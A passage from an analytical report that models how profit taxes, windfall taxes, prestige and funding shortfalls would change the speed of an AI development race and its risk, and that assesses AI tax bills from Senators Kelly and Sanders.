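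The accord has no penalties and sets no limit on speed, so it leaves the racing hurdle unchanged. It could still lower the risk by making labs do more safety work. If every lab raised its safety share from 5% to 25%, the risk would fall from 75% to 54%. It would fall further if the labs did not respond by putting 75% of their computing power into capability research. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4%. Gan does not model the audits themselves, and an auditor who caught a dangerous system in time could reduce the risk more than these figures show.

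### Adding prestige to the prize

Gan's model includes neither taxes nor prestige, so the extension below is this report's own calculation. It keeps the prize at 3 but splits it into 2 of money and 1 of prestige, which no government can tax. A tax on all profits reduces the value of every lab's business as well as the prize money, while a windfall tax falls only on the winner's prize money.

| Tax | Each lab's business, B | Prize, Π (money + prestige) | Hurdle | Hurdle if the whole prize were money |
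| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | 2 + 1 | 8.25% | 8.25% |
| 50% on all profits | 0.5 | 1 + 1 | 9.3% | 8.25% |
| 50% windfall tax | 1 | 1 + 1 | 6.75% | 5.75% |
| 100% windfall tax | 1 | 0 + 1 | 4.5% | 0.75% |

The tax on all profits makes the labs race harder. Before the tax, the winner has 4 and each loser has 1. After it, the winner has 2.5 and each loser has 0.5, so winning is worth five times as much as losing instead of four times. If the whole prize were money, the tax would halve both amounts and the ratio would stay at four, which is why the hurdle in the last column doesn't change.

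A windfall tax slows the labs because it shrinks the prize without taxing the losers' businesses. We can estimate the effects from the research shares and risks that Gan reports for similar hurdles. The 50% windfall tax would lengthen the period from 18 months to about 22 and lower the risk from 75% to about 66%. The 100% windfall tax would lengthen it to 29 months and lower the risk to 49%. The 50% tax on all profits would shorten it to about 15 months and raise the risk to about 80%.

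Prestige therefore limits what even a 100% windfall tax can do. Without prestige, the tax would lengthen the period to 55 months and cut the risk to 12%. Even if prestige made up only a tenth of the prize, the hurdle after the tax would be 2.1%, almost three times what it would be with no prestige.

### Who gets the prestige

The calculation assumes that a lab can value prestige in money. That is a strong assumption, since founders and researchers may care about credit while shareholders care about profit. It also assumes that a higher hurdle means faster work, which holds in Gan's main scenario but fails in some others, such as when the dangerous period is very short.

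A more important assumption is that only the winner gains prestige. Suppose that half the value of every lab's business is also untaxed prestige, because people admire any company near the frontier. The 50% tax on all profits would then lower the hurdle to 7.8% instead of raising it to 9.3%. In general, such a tax speeds up the race only when prestige is a larger share of the prize than of what the losers keep. The evidence on whether it is remains mixed. Barnhart thought the runner-up in a prestige race gets little, but scooped biologists still get almost half the citations. The result for the windfall tax does not depend on this assumption, because that tax does not affect B, whether B is profit or prestige.

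A different kind of model gives further reason to doubt that ordinary tax rates would change much. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) simulated developers who either follow safety precautions or ignore them to work faster. Those who ignore them risk losing everything, and developers tend to copy whoever does best. If ignoring precautions makes work 1.5 times as fast, developers would all be better off following them once ignoring them carries more than a 33% chance of disaster. But ignoring them still spreads as long as the chance is below 78%. Neither threshold depends on the size of the prize, provided the prize is much larger than the income developers earn along the way.

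In one example, the prize is 10,000, the race takes 100 steps, and the market pays 4 a step in the meantime. The prize is therefore worth 100 a step, and a tax would have to take 96% of it just to bring it level with market income. If more than 4% of the prize were prestige, which can't be taxed, no tax could do that.

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) studied incentives that depend on conduct. Safe developers could give up some of their own speed to slow a reckless rival. Severe enough penalties made safety win in all the conditions where it had been losing to recklessness, though in other conditions penalties held back useful innovation. Because the penalties slow a reckless developer, it loses its chance at the prestige as well as the money. A tax that took the same share of profits from careful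 and reckless winners would not have this effect.

### When the money runs short

Gan's labs never run out of funds. Relaxing that assumption can reverse the results in either direction.

The 50% tax on all profits made the labs hurry, but they might have to slow down if it also left them with far fewer chips. A lab that lost a tenth of its computing power could keep its old pace by raising capability research from 50% to 56% of what remained, leaving less for its customers. By this report's calculation, the tax would have to remove about 47% of the labs' computing power to bring them back to 18 months, and more to slow them further. A smaller loss would constrain real companies, because they need income from customers, which the model leaves out.

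The windfall tax could go wrong in the opposite way if it frightened investors and the labs saved money by cutting safety research from 5% to 1.25% of their computing power. Safety knowledge would then grow three-quarters as fast. Gan finds that this slower learning raises the risk at the original pace from 75% to 86%. The cut would probably more than cancel the benefit of the 50% windfall tax.

The Soviet N1 rocket makes this danger plausible, because its designers were short of money and went without a test stand for its first stage. The American supersonic airliner project ended when it lost all its funding, but Celera had enough cash to survive the fall in its share price.

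A tax is unlikely to take away all of AI companies' funding, because they have many investors and customers, and some belong to larger companies with profits from other businesses. It would more likely leave them short of money, as the Soviet government left the N1 moon rocket program. If income fell, companies with large computing contracts, such as Anthropic, would find it easier to cut spending that isn't under contract, which could include safety staff and slow tests. A government that wanted the tax to work by reducing funding would therefore need to protect safety work, perhaps by requiring tests before release.

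### Senator Kelly's bill

*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists options for American politicians, including taxes on windfall profits, AI revenue, data centres and tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process. One of the broadest current proposals is a bill from Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat. It would tax AI companies' "excess profits", the use of AI, and revenue from digital advertising, according to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026). The bill had no co-sponsors when he introduced it in September 2026.

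Senator Mark Kelly's *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026) says the Make AI Work for Americans Act would set up a trust fund for workers, jobseekers and communities. Kelly does not present the bill as a way to slow AI, and the fund could succeed even if the taxes had no effect on the race.

The tax on excess profits works mainly through the reward channel, and its effect would depend on the threshold. If only a runaway winner crossed the threshold, the tax would resemble the windfall tax in the worked example and slow the labs somewhat. If the threshold were low enough that every leading company crossed it, the tax would be closer to the tax on all profits, and could make prestige count for more. The effect also depends on deductions, because if a profitable technology company can subtract its spending on AI research from its taxable profits, a higher rate lowers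 the after-tax cost of that research today, much as an ordinary profits tax made the genome race cheaper for Celera's parent.

Companies would owe the tax on AI use even while they were losing money, so it could slow development by reducing the income that pays for it. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes another bill that would work in much the same way. But unless such a tax also covered a company's own use of its models, it would make serving customers less profitable and leave research untaxed. Both need the same chips, so companies might shift some of them to research. A tax on all computing power would avoid this problem, but it would also make safety research more expensive unless lawmakers exempted that research.

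Under U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, companies would pay a one-time tax in shares rather than cash. According to Roll Call, it would give the government a 50% stake in AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales. The tax would take no cash out of their budgets, although investors might fear a second one. Private owners would lose half of all future profits, whether their company won or lost, much as they would under the 50% tax that raised the hurdle to 9.3%. But the shares would also give the government half the votes in every large American AI company, so it could press all of them to slow down together, including those whose leaders cared more about being first than about the money.
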